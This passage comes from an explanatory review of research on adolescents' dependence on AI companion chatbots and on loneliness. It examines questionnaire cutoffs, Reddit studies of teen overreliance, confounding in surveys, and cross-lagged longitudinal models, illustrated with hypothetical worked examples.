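Whether a study measures dependence or only use matters because the two can have opposite associations with the same outcome. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou. At an average level of human connectedness, those who used AI for companionship scored 1.175 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. But among the 168 users, each extra point on a five-point dependence index was associated with 0.752 points more loneliness. A survey at one point in time can't explain either association, but using companionship use as a stand-in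 for dependence would have wrongly linked dependence to less loneliness.

### Where to draw the line

To report how many adolescents are dependent, researchers have to decide which scores on a scale count as dependence. Huang and colleagues counted a student as dependent if the average of the five answers was above 2. By this rule, 17.14% of their 3,843 students were dependent in the spring term of 2022 and 24.19% in the autumn term.

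Answers ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). On such a scale, 2 would ordinarily mean "disagree" and 3 "agree". The midpoint is 2.5, so the cutoff falls on the disagreeing side. The table shows how the cutoff would classify four imaginary students.

| Student | Feels dependent | Uses AI too much | Harm | Withdrawal | Loss of control | Average | Counted as dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
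| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | No |

Student A disagrees with four of the five statements and still qualifies. Student B thinks she uses AI too much but reports no harm, withdrawal or loss of control, yet she gets the same score as Student C, who reports all three. Student D strongly agrees that she can't cut down and agrees that she is upset without AI, but she doesn't qualify because she disagrees so firmly with the other three statements.

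Between 9% and 16% of students reported each symptom in spring, and between 14% and 20% did in autumn. More students counted as dependent than reported any single symptom, including loss of control.

The item on harm is the most telling, because dependence requires harm. In spring, 9.35% of students said that AI use was jeopardising their studies and relationships. Even if all of them were among the 17.14% classed as dependent, at least 45% of that group (7.79 of 17.14 percentage points) reported no such harm. In autumn, when 14.08% of students reported harm, the figure was at least 42% (10.11 of 24.19 points). So at most 9.35% of students in spring and 14.08% in autumn could have met the full definition by their own account. The real shares would be lower, because some students who reported harm presumably had no trouble stopping. These calculations assume that "reporting" a symptom meant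 choosing 3 or 4.

A loose cutoff is most misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose that 3% of students are dependent, and that a scale correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It would flag 2.7% of all students correctly and 14.6% wrongly. The total, about 17%, is almost exactly the spring figure, but fewer than one in six of the flagged students would be dependent. Nobody knows the true error rates of Huang and colleagues' scale, because finding them would require clinical interviews with some of the students.

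The rise between the two terms is harder to dismiss than the levels, because the cutoff was the same both times. The average score also rose, from 1.52 to 1.70. But these students were probably not thinking of companions. The questionnaire's definition of AI included service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. The published definition also lists ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and ERNIE Bot the following year, so few students can have used either when they answered. Diel and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as one of dependence on chatbots built on large language models.

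The 17% and 24% figures are therefore poor estimates of how many adolescents depend on AI companions. The study's finding that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse, relies on the same measure.

Some cutoffs are even looser. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A category that includes three-quarters of users doesn't help much in identifying those who are in trouble.

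### What teenagers and parents write on Reddit

Teenagers answering a scale can only rate the same few statements, but posts on Reddit, a public discussion site, show what some of them say unprompted. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues searched the Character.AI forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy", or variants of "addict". They used a language model to find authors who appeared to be 13 to 17 and checked the results by hand. One researcher then coded the remaining 318 posts, from 291 accounts, using Griffiths's six components.

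Conflict was the most common component. In 19% of the posts, users were frustrated at being unable to stop, and in 13% they put Character.AI ahead of everything else. One teenager had skipped classes to use it. Another had given up drawing and reading. Attachment to the characters appeared in 14% of posts, and damaged or neglected relationships in 8%.

Several of the textbook signs of addiction were much rarer. Only 5% of posts described a relapse, and 1.6% described needing more use to stay satisfied. The largest group under withdrawal, 7% of posts, came from teenagers upset by changes to the site. Some were grieving for a deleted character, but disliking an update is not the same as being unable to cope without the product. These low figures are a little surprising, because the search terms picked out people talking about addiction. But they don't show that the symptoms are rare among such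 teenagers, since someone writing a post has no reason to mention every symptom.

In their 2026 study, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi used a broader sample, starting with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model classified as likely written by teenagers. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two of the researchers interpreted the groups.

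Some of these accounts show why hours of use and grades are poor guides to harm. One author used a companion almost every day and neglected sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. This neglect, more than the frequency of use, made it look like dependence. Another did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

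Some authors in the same collection described benefits. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Any of these authors might also score highly on a scale that measured how emotionally important the chatbot was to them.

Both studies searched for signs of overreliance, so they were bound to find a lot of it. Berkane and colleagues instead used general forums for teenagers and for parents, where casual users and sceptics also write. They analysed 1,489 posts from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents', written between January 2023 and July 2026. They included posts that named a companion app or described someone using any AI for company, emotional support or similar purposes.

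Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more often than any other risk, in 19% of their posts, and parents raised it in 16% of theirs. One teenager described a session of about forty hours over two days without food or sleep. Parents wrote more about behavior they could see, such as a child using Character.AI after bedtime, and less about attachment. They also seldom mentioned benefits that teenagers often described, such as emotional support, which was in 27% of teenagers' posts and 5% of parents'.

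Berkane and colleagues started with separate categories for attachment and dependence but merged them because they found the two hard to tell apart in practice. A teenager who writes that she "can't live without" a character may mean that she loves it, that she has tried to leave and failed, or that she is exaggerating. A researcher reading an old post can't ask her which she meant, as an interviewer could.

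Three of the figures above are close by coincidence and don't confirm one another, because they are shares of different things. About 19% of posts in the Character.AI study described frustration at being unable to stop, but those posts were selected for words about addiction. In the teenagers' forums, 19% of the posts that touch on companions raised attachment or dependence. Only the third figure, the 17% of Huang and colleagues' students who counted as dependent in spring, is a share of a group of adolescents.

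None of the Reddit studies can show how common dependence is. People who write about their use on a forum differ from those who don't, and a teenager who lost interest in a companion after a week has little to post about. In the two studies that searched for overreliance, researchers inferred posters' ages from the text, while Berkane and colleagues treated posts in the teenagers' forums as written by teenagers. Parents often post because they have just discovered something alarming, and many of the children they describe are not yet adolescents. The studies are most useful for showing that some teenagers describe experiencing all three parts of dependence, and for suggesting what a better questionnaire should cover.

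### The dispute over addiction

Researchers disagree about whether addiction is the right model for dependence on AI companions. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues used an addiction framework to code the posts they studied, but preferred the word "overreliance". They note other scholars' objections that technology addiction scales derive from research on substance abuse and that high engagement is harmful only if it causes distress or impairment. Diel and colleagues doubt that questionnaire items written about smartphones apply to chatbots, and warn against treating neutral or beneficial relationships with chatbots as an illness.

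Griffiths's components are especially hard to apply to AI companions because most of them also describe friendship. A 14-year-old with a new best friend may think about her all day, feel better after talking to her, want more and more time with her, mope when she is away, argue with her parents about the phone, and make up with her after every quarrel. On paper, the 14-year-old shows all six components. This overlap matters more for companions than for smartphones, because people treat companions as friends but seldom love a smartphone for its own sake.

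There have been false alarms about addiction before. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier generation worried about addiction to the radio, and they conclude that "excessive panic" about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. Their data provide only weak reassurance about companions, for the reasons already given, but their concern that alarm can exceed the evidence is fair. If adults treat a lonely teenager's use as an addiction, the obvious remedy is to take the chatbot away, which does nothing about the loneliness. One poster in the 2026 Reddit study had used a companion app to manage their mental health and lost access to it because of an age restriction.

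Nagata and colleagues defend a framework of problematic use, citing gaming as a precedent. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, includes gaming disorder, and the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5-TR, lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. Nagata and colleagues also argue that, in research on other digital media, problematic patterns of use may be more strongly linked to poor mental health than the amount or content of use. This second argument is partly circular, because a scale that includes items about distress and impairment will tend to correlate with depression more strongly than a count of hours would, even if the technology has no effect on its users.

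A better reply to the friendship objection is that the girl with the new best friend doesn't usually want to stop seeing her, and hasn't tried to and failed. Some of the teenagers on the Character.AI forum had tried to stop and failed, and were asking strangers how to quit something they believed was ruining their sleep or their schoolwork. Their problem is recognisable without measuring salience, mood modification or tolerance, which could all be dropped from the scales with little loss. Loss of control and harm are the main things that separate dependence from affection, while distress at losing the companion is common to both.

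This narrower idea of dependence leaves open whether companions act on people in a similar way to drugs, and researchers don't need to settle that to find out which teenagers are struggling. They could ask companion users whether they want to cut down, ask those who do to try it for a week, and record the results. The daily role-player would manage easily, but the isolated boy might not. Because the chatbot is his only confidant, the researchers would have to make sure he had a person to talk to before asking him to try.

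## Why lonelier adolescents are found among the users

In surveys from several countries, young people who turn to chatbots for company or comfort tend to be lonelier or more distressed, or to have lower self-esteem, than those who don't. The chatbots may be causing this, but the same pattern would appear if they had no effect and lonely teenagers were more inclined to try them.

### What the surveys found

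Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Of these, 234 said they had had a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month (Dolan, 2025, *Do chatbots fill a social void?*). But when the researchers read the students' descriptions, they found that most of these conversations were practical, such as getting help with schoolwork. Only 39 students had chatted casually with a chatbot or sought emotional support from one. On average, those 39 were lonelier and felt less supported than students who used chatbots for practical purposes and students who didn't use them.

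These differences were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them, but they could still be small. An average based on 39 students has a margin of error of about ±0.3 SD. Herbener also cautioned that students especially interested in chatbots may have been more likely to take part, and that a one-time survey can't establish whether chatbot use causes loneliness.

Gallup found a similar link in a much larger survey with the Digital Wellness Lab. The survey covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that these users were lonelier than the rest. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, whether AI affected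 their social lives, or whether "other circumstances help explain these relationships".

The Ontario Health and Peer Relations Study covered 39,761 Canadian students in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 57.7% of these students met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. About 35% of all the students therefore met the criteria, which are probably closer to a screening threshold than a diagnosis. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, said the result didn't mean AI was causing the problems.

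The largest of these surveys measured self-esteem, not loneliness. *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) used a Czech school survey of 42,772 students aged 13 to 17 and sorted them into three groups by their self-esteem at home, at school and among peers. In the low self-esteem group, 43% had talked to a chatbot as a friend, compared with 25% in the high group. The low group also had the most symptoms of anxiety and depression, with a median score of 6 out of 12, against 3 in the high group.

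The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.24 for friend-like use, which is easy to misread as "more than twice as likely". About 43% of the students with low self-esteem had talked to a chatbot as a friend, compared with 25% of the other group, so they were about 1.7 times as likely to have done so. The odds ratio is higher because it compares odds of 43 to 57 with odds of 25 to 75. According to the paper, the link is a robust co-occurrence, but the survey can't show what caused it.

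In *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs (2025) surveyed 303 adolescents at five Flemish secondary schools in 2023 about Snapchat's My AI. They didn't ask about loneliness, but their study helps to explain who tries a chatbot. Younger students were more likely to have messaged My AI and reported more positive emotions afterwards, though the researchers warned that younger adolescents report more positive emotions in general.

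| Survey | AI use | Outcome | Association | Adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, from Dolan | Casual or supportive chats in the past month (2.4%) | Loneliness; feeling supported | Users lonelier and less supported; size not given | Not stated |
| Gallup, from Gault | Used AI as a companion (33%) | Loneliness | Users lonelier; size not given | Not stated |
| Ontario, from the University of Ottawa | Asked AI for emotional support or personal advice (21%) | Serious emotional problems | 57.7% of users, 29.2% of others; 26% higher prevalence among users after adjustment | Demographics, loneliness, sense of mattering to others, AI use for schoolwork |
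| Czech survey | Talked to AI as a friend; AI helped when lonely or sad | Self-esteem | 43% of low group, 25% of high group; 17% and 6% | Nothing |
| Flanders, from Vanhoffelen and colleagues | Ever messaged My AI (69.8%) | Emotions after chatting | More positive among younger users; no link with negative emotions | Gender, family's social standing, time on social media |

### A companion that does nothing

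In a hypothetical school of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers and a quarter of the others use an AI companion, which has no effect on how lonely anyone is.

| | Users | Non-users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not lonely | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Share who are lonely | 33% | 14% | 20% |

A third of the users are lonely, compared with a seventh of the non-users. A researcher who surveyed this school would find users 2.3 times as likely to be lonely, although the companion had made nobody lonelier. The link is an example of reverse causation, since loneliness leads to use and not the other way around.

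The companion could be reducing loneliness even if users are lonelier than non-users. If it ended the loneliness of 20 of the 100 lonely users, 27% of users would still be lonely, nearly twice the share among non-users. It would have to end the loneliness of 57 of the 100 for users to be no lonelier than non-users.

A harmful companion could produce the same table. Suppose loneliness had no influence on which teenagers used the companion, and a seventh of both future users and non-users were lonely to begin with. About 43 of the 300 users would have been lonely before they started. If the companion then made another 57 lonely, the researcher would again find 100 lonely users and 100 lonely non-users. The researcher could not determine from these four numbers alone which explanation was true.

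Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* gives the unadjusted Ontario ratio as 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.04). The sample of nearly 40,000 students makes this estimate very precise, but the association could still be entirely due to which students turn to AI, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve that.

Use and loneliness can also be linked when neither affects the other. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 teenagers are socially anxious. Half of them use a companion because typing to a machine feels safer than talking, while a quarter of the others use one out of curiosity. Anxiety also makes it harder to find friends, so 60% of the anxious teenagers are lonely, compared with 10% of the rest. The 300 users then include 80 lonely teenagers (27%), and the 700 non-users include 120 (17%). Social anxiety is a confounder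 because it increases both companion use and loneliness.

### Likely confounders

There is some evidence that anxious people are drawn to chatbots. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 adults aged 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. People with more attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection by those close to them, were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. Lonelier people were too, but only in the younger group. Both results fit the example above, though no participants were under 18, and people who find chatbots easier to deal with don't necessarily use them more.

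Trouble at home could have a similar effect. A boy whose parents fight every evening may be lonely and have nobody at home to confide in. In the Czech survey, the high and low self-esteem groups differed by 1.33 points on the four-point scale for home, but by only half a point on the scale for peers. This suggests that family life accounts for much of the difference between the groups, although the peer questions were less reliable. The Czech paper cites a finding by Piombo and colleagues that a group of adolescents with little family support used AI more intensively and trusted it more than they trusted their parents or peers.

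Mental illness that began before the AI use could also explain why users are lonelier. A depressed girl may stop answering her friends' messages and lie awake at night, when only a chatbot will reply. Neurodivergence could matter too. An autistic boy may be left out at school and find typing more comfortable than speaking. If a survey has no question about autism, his loneliness will seem linked to his chatbot use.

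Some teenagers may come across chatbots simply because they spend so much time online. In the Flemish study, each extra half-hour a day on social media was associated with about 12% higher odds of having messaged My AI. Gallup also found that 42% of young people with very high digital attachment reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), an article in a Russian newspaper. A teenager who is always on her phone might therefore be both lonelier and more likely to have an AI companion, even if the companion doesn't contribute to her loneliness.

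Gallup's researchers also looked at young people who had no close friend of any kind, online or in person. Having no trusted adult outside the family stood out as a characteristic of this group. Gault reports that the link remained substantial after the researchers accounted for country, gender, age, whether the person lived in a city, and how well they got on with their parents. The finding concerns friendship, not AI use. But a teenager without such an adult to turn to has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot, so researchers who study companions should also measure whether teenagers have one.

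### What adjustment can and cannot fix

Researchers deal with a confounder by comparing people who are alike in that respect. In the social anxiety example, they would find that 60% of anxious users and 60% of anxious non-users were lonely. Among those without anxiety, 10% of both users and non-users would be lonely. The apparent effect of the companion would correctly disappear.

Adjusting for a confounder works only if the survey measures it well. Suppose the survey's question about anxiety misses a quarter of the anxious teenagers, equally often among users and non-users. Those 50 teenagers are counted as "not anxious", and among everyone counted that way, 16% of users are lonely, compared with 12% of non-users. The companion again appears to do harm, even though the researchers adjusted for anxiety.

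Unmeasured differences between students may explain part of the Ontario result. Serious emotional problems were about twice as common among students who had sought emotional support from AI, and 26% more common after adjustment. The University of Ottawa's list of adjustments does not include social anxiety, family conflict or neurodivergence, any of which could account for some of the 26%. Medical Dialogues reports that students who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems. Homework help seems unlikely to do much emotional damage, so frequent AI users may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't capture.

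The Ontario adjustment could also have removed part of a real effect of AI use. One of the factors was loneliness, which may be a reason for using AI but may also be a result of it. If it is a result, adjusting for it hides any harm that AI use causes by making adolescents lonelier.

To see how, imagine another 1,000 teenagers, 500 of whom are randomly assigned to use a companion, so that there is no confounding. The companion raises the share who are lonely from 20% to 40%. Among users and non-users alike, half of the lonely teenagers are distressed, compared with a tenth of the others.

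| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 200, of whom 100 distressed | 100, of whom 50 distressed |
| Not lonely | 300, of whom 30 distressed | 400, of whom 40 distressed |
| All | 130 of 500 distressed (26%) | 90 of 500 distressed (18%) |

Suppose a companion causes distress in 40 teenagers, entirely by making them lonelier. A researcher who adjusts for loneliness will compare lonely users with lonely non-users and find that 50% of each group are distressed. Among teenagers who aren't lonely, the researcher will find that 10% of users and 10% of non-users are distressed. The researcher will then report that the companion has no effect, because adjusting for loneliness removed all of the harm from the estimate.

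The Ontario figures therefore fit two opposite explanations. If loneliness came first, adjusting for it was right, and the unadjusted ratio greatly exaggerates any effect of AI. If AI use made students lonelier, the adjustment removed some real harm from the estimate. Each explanation is probably true of some students. The survey recorded loneliness only once, so it can't show how lonely students were before they first asked a chatbot for help.

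Adjusting for time spent with friends can hide displacement, even though it is the most natural adjustment to make. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* treats lost offline contact as a possible step between using a companion and becoming lonely. If companions cause loneliness this way, a researcher who compares only users and non-users with equal amounts of human contact excludes displacement from the result.

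Age and country are safer to adjust for, since using a chatbot can't change either. Screen time is harder to adjust for, because talking to a chatbot is itself screen time. Vanhoffelen and colleagues adjusted for overall time on social media but deliberately not for time on Snapchat, because some adolescents may open Snapchat mainly to talk to its chatbot, My AI.

### Who uses chatbots this way, and why

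Surveys are weak evidence about cause and effect, but they are a reasonable way to find out which adolescents use chatbots for support. The Ontario headline figures are more useful when recalculated to compare students with and without serious emotional problems. About 35% of students with serious emotional problems had asked AI for emotional help or advice, compared with 14% of other students. Still, about two-thirds of the students with serious problems had not done so.

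Most users are not in an obviously vulnerable group, although some isolated teenagers confide only in a chatbot. In the Czech survey, the low self-esteem group made up 30% of the sample and, by a rough calculation from the published percentages, about 40% of those who had talked to a chatbot as a friend. In Gallup's survey, 93% of young people had a close friend they saw in person. Even if everyone without such a friend used an AI companion, at least 78% of companion users would still have one.

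In Ontario, girls, gender-diverse students and students who were not White were more likely to seek emotional support from AI. The evidence on age is inconsistent. Older students in Ontario sought this support slightly more often, and older teenagers in the survey by McBain and colleagues were more likely to seek mental health advice from chatbots, according to AJMC (2026), an American medical news outlet. But in a survey of 2,458 American students aged 11 to 18, Myers, Kouros and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*, found that students in grades 6 to 8 used AI for social and emotional support more often than high school students. Only 53% of eligible students completed that survey, which may have affected the comparison.

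The 39 Danish students who used chatbots socially tended to start a conversation when they were lonely or in a bad mood, or when they wanted to talk about something that was bothering them. Feeling friendship with the chatbot did not predict use, and Herbener concluded that these students were mostly using it to cope with bad feelings. That fits the compensation hypothesis, though the sample is small.

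Czech teenagers also used chatbots for questions they might find embarrassing. In the low self-esteem group, 39% would rather ask AI than a person about relationships or sex, compared with 27% of the high self-esteem group. A quarter of the low group and 16% of the high group had used AI to practise talking to a romantic partner. The survey did not track whether the students went on to have the real conversation.

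In the American school survey, 21% of students had shared mental health concerns with AI and 13% had used it to try to improve their mental health. Myers and colleagues also report that 65% believed AI had helped them or a friend, while 9% reported harmful experiences. Like the Replika users' answers about their relationships, these reports of help and harm are partly guesses at what would have happened without the AI.

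*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* raises the possibility that lonely and socially anxious people are both the most drawn to companions and the most harmed by them. They already get little practice with others in person, so losing some of it to a chatbot could set their social skills back further. The same companion might not affect a confident girl with many friends. An average over all adolescent users would then understate the harm to the anxious ones, and none of these surveys can show whether such harm occurs.

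An adult who discovers that a student has been confiding in a chatbot can still use the association without knowing what causes it. Tracy Vaillancourt, who worked on the Ontario study with Bonnesen, recommends asking the student, openly and without judgement, why they turned to AI. That seems sensible, since 58% of the Ontario students who had done so met the threshold for serious emotional problems. The rest did not, so the adult shouldn't assume the answer.

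## What studies that follow people over time show

Researchers can find out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first by surveying the same people again months later. The participants still choose whether to use a chatbot, so these studies can't prove that one causes the other, but they can rule out some explanations that a single survey leaves open. Only one of the main studies so far followed adolescents.

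### The cross-lagged model

The usual tool for data like these is the cross-lagged panel model. Its basic equation predicts how lonely a person is at one round of questions, or wave, from her loneliness and her AI use at the wave before:

L(t) = a × L(t−1) + b × U(t−1) + e(t)

L is loneliness, U is AI use, t is the wave, and e is the part of loneliness the equation does not predict. Those who are lonely in spring tend to be lonely in autumn too, and a reflects how much people keep their position from one wave to the next. The possible effect of AI use is b. If two girls were equally lonely in spring but one used a companion 1 SD more, and b is 0.1, the model predicts that the heavier user will be 0.1 SD lonelier than the other in autumn.

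A matching equation predicts AI use from earlier AI use and earlier loneliness. Researchers can then compare how strongly AI use predicts later loneliness with how strongly loneliness predicts later AI use.

Comparing girls with the same loneliness score in spring doesn't solve the problem of reverse causation, because people have good and bad weeks, and a single score doesn't capture how lonely a girl usually is. If it did, and lonely girls were merely keener on AI companions, users and non-users with the same spring score should be equally lonely in autumn, and b should be zero.

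### How stable differences mislead it

In an imaginary school, depression and AI dependence don't affect each other. Every student has a usual level of each, and students from unhappy homes tend to have high levels of both. Questionnaire scores reflect a student's usual level plus the effects of that particular week. Depression scores correlate at 0.8 from one term to the next, while dependence scores fluctuate more and correlate at only 0.4. Depression and dependence correlate with each other at 0.2, both within a term and from one term to the next, because only their usual levels are linked.

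From these numbers we can work out what the cross-lagged model would report. Its coefficient is r × (1 − s) / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between depression and dependence and s is the term-to-term correlation of the outcome:

- from depression to later dependence, 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.96 = 0.125
- from dependence to later depression, 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.96 = 0.042

A researcher would conclude that depression makes students dependent and that dependence has little effect on their mood, although neither affects the other. The model makes this error because a single dependence score is a poor measure of a student's usual dependence. Her depression score therefore helps predict her later dependence, since both partly reflect her home life. Depression scores are more stable over time, so her dependence score adds less when predicting her later depression.

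Conventional cross-lagged models don't adequately separate stable differences between people from change within a person, as *Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety in adolescence* points out. The random-intercept version does separate them. It splits each person's score into her usual level, which is the random intercept, and her departure from it at each wave. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts*, which used the method to study teenagers who meet people they know from the internet, describes the cross-lagged effects as links between one departure and the next. In symbols, with small letters for departures:

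l(t) = a × l(t−1) + b × u(t−1) + e(t)

If a girl normally talks to her companion for 20 minutes a day but talked to it for 45 in March, her departure for March is +25 minutes. The coefficient b now depends on whether she is lonelier in June than she usually is, not on whether she is lonelier than her classmates. In the imaginary school, the model would correctly estimate both coefficients at about zero.

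This version needs at least three waves. If a girl scores 4 in spring and 6 in autumn, her usual level might be 5, or it might be 4 and she had an unusually bad autumn. We can't tell which from two scores. Two measures at two waves give four sets of scores, with 10 variances and covariances among them, but the model has 13 unknowns: three for usual levels, three for departures at the first wave, four for the paths between waves, and three for what the paths leave unexplained. Adding participants can't fix this. A third wave raises the unknowns to 20 and the variances and covariances to 21, which is just enough.

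*The Relationship Between Physical Activity and Mobile Phone Addiction Among Adolescents* used three waves of data. Teenagers who usually exercised more tended to have less problematic phone use, with a strong correlation of −0.68 between their usual levels. The link within individuals was weaker. When a teenager's phone use was 1 standard deviation (SD) more problematic than usual, her exercise six months later was about 0.26 SD below her own norm. No comparable figures exist for teenagers and AI companions.

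Even the random-intercept version doesn't prove causation, because it removes only confounders that stay constant, such as a persistently unhappy home. A girl whose boyfriend leaves her in February may talk to her companion more in March and still be lonelier than usual in June. In the model, her loneliness would look like an effect of the companion, even if the breakup caused both.

### Chinese adolescents in 2022

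Huang and colleagues surveyed 5,057 Chinese students in the spring term of 2022 and analysed the 3,843 who answered again in the autumn. Their average age was about 13. The team fitted cross-lagged models, adjusting for age, gender and how well off the students thought their families were.

| From spring to autumn | Coefficient (β) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Depression to later AI dependence | 0.104 | below 0.001 |
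| AI dependence to later depression | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| Anxiety to later AI dependence | 0.078 | below 0.001 |
| AI dependence to later anxiety | 0.018 | 0.191 |

The effects that Huang and colleagues classed as medium-sized, with cross-lagged coefficients between 0.07 and 0.12, are smaller than that label suggests. If two students were equally dependent in spring but one was 1 SD more depressed, that student would score about 0.07 points higher on the four-point dependence scale in autumn.

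With only two waves of data, the team couldn't use random intercepts, so stable differences between students may account for some of this result. The imaginary school showed a similar pattern, with a clear link from depression to dependence and a weak one in the other direction. But stable differences probably aren't the whole explanation. If dependence scores correlated at 0.4 over half a year, depression scores would have to correlate at about 0.9 for stable differences alone to produce a ratio of nearly six to one, and moods are rarely that steady in early adolescence.

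The finding that dependence didn't predict later depression has attracted more interest, because Huang and colleagues took it as a reason not to panic. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.045. By the team's benchmarks, this rules out a medium effect but not a small one. Surveys a term apart would also miss any harm that appeared and faded within a few weeks, as Huang and colleagues note.

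The team also looked at why distressed students became more dependent. Students who were more depressed in spring were slightly more likely in autumn to use AI to avoid being alone or to escape their problems, and those motives in spring predicted dependence in autumn. Using AI for entertainment or information did not predict dependence. This fits the compensation hypothesis, but the effects are tiny. For escape, multiplying the two steps (0.072 × 0.115) gives 0.008, or about 8% of the total link between depression and later dependence. For avoiding being alone, it is about 5%. The calculation also assumes that each step would repeat over the following term, because two waves of data can't show depression, motive and dependence in order.

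About 1,200 students dropped out between the waves. They differed from those who stayed in depression, anxiety and dependence, but only by around 0.1 SD, so their absence is unlikely to have changed the results much. The study's date is a bigger limitation, because few students can have used ChatGPT in 2022. The dependence scale also covered AI of any kind, so the study provides little evidence about a 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night.

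### Adults followed for up to a year

The longest multi-wave study of chatbots and loneliness followed adults. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people with an average age of 40 answered at least one survey, and 979 answered all four. At each wave, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included regular conversation and companionship, but also advice on life decisions, so some participants may have counted asking a chatbot about changing jobs.

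The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about how emotionally isolated participants felt from other people, greater isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and more use predicted greater isolation four months after that. They also used a broader and more stable scale of social connection. On that scale, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but their use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

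Both measures therefore support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, while only one suggests that chatbots then make them lonelier. A chatbot might leave someone feeling cut off without changing her broader sense that she has friends and belongs somewhere. A stable scale also leaves less change to predict, so the researchers could have missed a small effect on it. The result for the single question might also be a fluke. We can't choose between these explanations based on only one result being statistically significant, because two such results may differ very little in size. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

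The researchers checked whether breakups and house moves were confounders that made people lonely and also drove them to chatbots. If they were, chatbot use should have risen after such events. According to Hedrih, it didn't, though breakups were followed by lower social connection. The check can't rule out slower or more private changes, such as a friendship that cools over several months.

A Japanese study gives less reason to worry about loneliness. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 adults for six months and compared seven uses of ChatGPT, from conversation to translation. At a single point in time, people who asked it questions or sought its advice were lonelier and had lower well-being. Over the six months, however, the study found no evidence that these uses lowered well-being by making people lonelier. The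 paper suggests that the effects may be short-lived, but the results would look the same if ChatGPT had no effect and lonely people asked it for more advice.

Programming was the only use linked to declining well-being over the six months, which few people would have predicted. Loneliness played no part in this link. When researchers test seven uses in several ways, some associations will appear by chance, and others may reflect the kind of job that involves programming. If conversation had shown the same result, readers could easily have taken it as evidence that companionship does harm.

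*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed a group closer in age to adolescents, in three waves over a short period. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were slightly less lonely at the next wave, scoring about 0.9 points lower on the loneliness scale if they were 1 SD above average in perceived support. But perceived support also predicted more anxiety about social interaction (0.16 SD per SD), which in turn predicted more loneliness (about 0.2). These two paths work in opposite directions, so a study that measured only total loneliness could miss both. However, the estimates come from a conventional cross-lagged model, and socially anxious students may already be more likely to find chatbots supportive.

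### Character.AI users a year later

Stanford researchers have studied people who already use a companion app, starting with a one-time survey of 1,131 American adults on Character.AI (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Rise of AI Companions*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*). Those who chose companionship as their main reason for using the app scored 0.48 lower on well-being, apparently in points on a seven-point scale. The gap was wider among those who used the app more intensively or disclosed more to it.

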